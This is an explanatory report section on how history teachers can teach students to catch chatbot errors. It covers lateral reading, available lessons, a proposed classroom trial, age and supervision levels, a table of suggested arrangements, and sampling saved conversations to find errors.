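### Evidence from history classes

Researchers have published very little on how history students deal with chatbot errors. Li and colleagues' study was on statistics, Steinbach and colleagues' was on mathematics, and most participants in the other studies were engineering students, computing students or adults answering general questions. No published trial seems to have planted errors in a history chatbot and measured how school students dealt with them.

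History teachers have lateral reading, a method researchers developed for websites, in which a student leaves the page and opens new browser tabs to read about it in other sources. Sam Wineburg and Nadav Ziv write in Education Week (2024) that their team's earlier research showed young people judging online content by how it looks and sounds. They expect this to be a bigger problem with chatbots, whose invented answers also sound persuasive, and want schools to teach students to search for confirmation.

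Teachers can find ready-made lessons on checking chatbot answers. Mah's *How do I fact-check AI search results?* provides a 60-minute lesson for history and social science in which students use lateral reading to evaluate AI answers. In the Digital Inquiry Group's *AI Chatbot Claims*, students learn how chatbots produce information and then investigate a chatbot's claims. Neither source is a study of whether its lesson works.

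*Discussing Credibility and Corroboration* (2026) studies lateral reading lessons, but it looks at how students reason about digital sources, not chatbot answers. The skill may not fully transfer to chatbots. A student can judge a whole web page by looking up the organization behind it. A chatbot's answer has no such author and may mix true and false statements, so the student has to check each important claim separately.

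A school could help fill this gap with a small trial. Half the classes would take a lateral reading lesson, and then all the classes would get the same answer with one planted error. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 15% to 35% in the share of students who catch the error, the school would need about 73 students in each group. It would need more in practice, because students in the same class tend to resemble each other.

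### Choosing by age, stakes and supervision

For *Don't Forget the Teachers*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2025) interviewed six makers of educational technology and 23 educators in 2023 and 2024. The companies concentrated on technical problems such as made-up answers. The educators felt best equipped to handle those problems and worried more about effects on learning and on their own work.

That confidence is reasonable when the teacher sees the answers, but less so when students chat with the tool privately and the teacher depends on them to notice errors. How freely students use the tool should therefore depend on how much supervision the school can provide.

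The evidence on age is thin. Ozturk and colleagues found that learners aged 10 to 13 set their chatbots to sound more confident than those aged 14 to 18 did, but the groups had only 24 and 15 members. The earlier studies they cite had mixed results. In one, children aged 6 to 11 overestimated how intelligent voice assistants were, while in another, school-age children were more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults were. Even adults missed most errors in the statistics lesson, so relying on children to catch them would be unwise.

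How much students already know may matter as much as their age. In comments published by Stevens Institute of Technology, Tiffany Li, the statistics study's lead author, suggests that a chatbot may not be suitable when students meet a topic for the first time. It could be more useful once they have learned the basics and are preparing for a test. In a history course, students might read the textbook chapter in the first week and use the chatbot for revision in the third.

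The table gives reasonable starting points. They are judgments from the evidence above, since no study has compared these arrangements.

| Situation | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| Young children | The teacher asks the chatbot, checks the answer and then shows it to the class |
| Students new to a topic | Textbook and teacher first, chatbot after a short quiz on the basics |
| Revising well-known facts | Live chat with search, short answers and a reference answer after each exercise |
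| Research for an essay | A chosen collection with the supporting sentence on screen, and sources handed in with the essay |
| Deadlines, exam rules and grades | A link to the official page or an answer that staff wrote in advance |
| Use at home | A report button, saved conversations and a regular check by the teacher |

The table includes a row on deadlines because four of the ten most heavily used chatbots in *EduWild* answered questions about a syllabus. A wrong due date can lower a student's grade, and knowing history won't help the student notice the error.

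Having a person approve every message, as tutors did in the LearnLM trial, protects students most, but it is hardly practical for one teacher with 30 students chatting at once. Most of the tutors' edits concerned pace, clarity or tone, so a school that used this approach only to catch factual errors would give its staff a lot of other work.

Reading a random sample of conversations takes less work. If 10% of conversations contain an error, a sample of 20 has about an 88% chance of including at least one that does (1 − 0.9²⁰). At the typical length in *EduWild*, 20 conversations are roughly 12,000 words, or about an hour's reading. Students should know in advance that a teacher may read their conversations.

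Sampling finds errors only after students have seen them. When an error turns up, the teacher should search the saved conversations for the same question and correct the answer for the whole class, including students who never reported a problem.

Wineburg and Ziv, in Education Week (2025), suggest that teachers also ask whether they can use a tool in a way that models the thinking they want to teach. A chatbot that gives students one confident account of why a war began could fail that test even if every fact is right. It might pass if the teacher has it produce two rival accounts and the class spends the lesson checking both against the documents.
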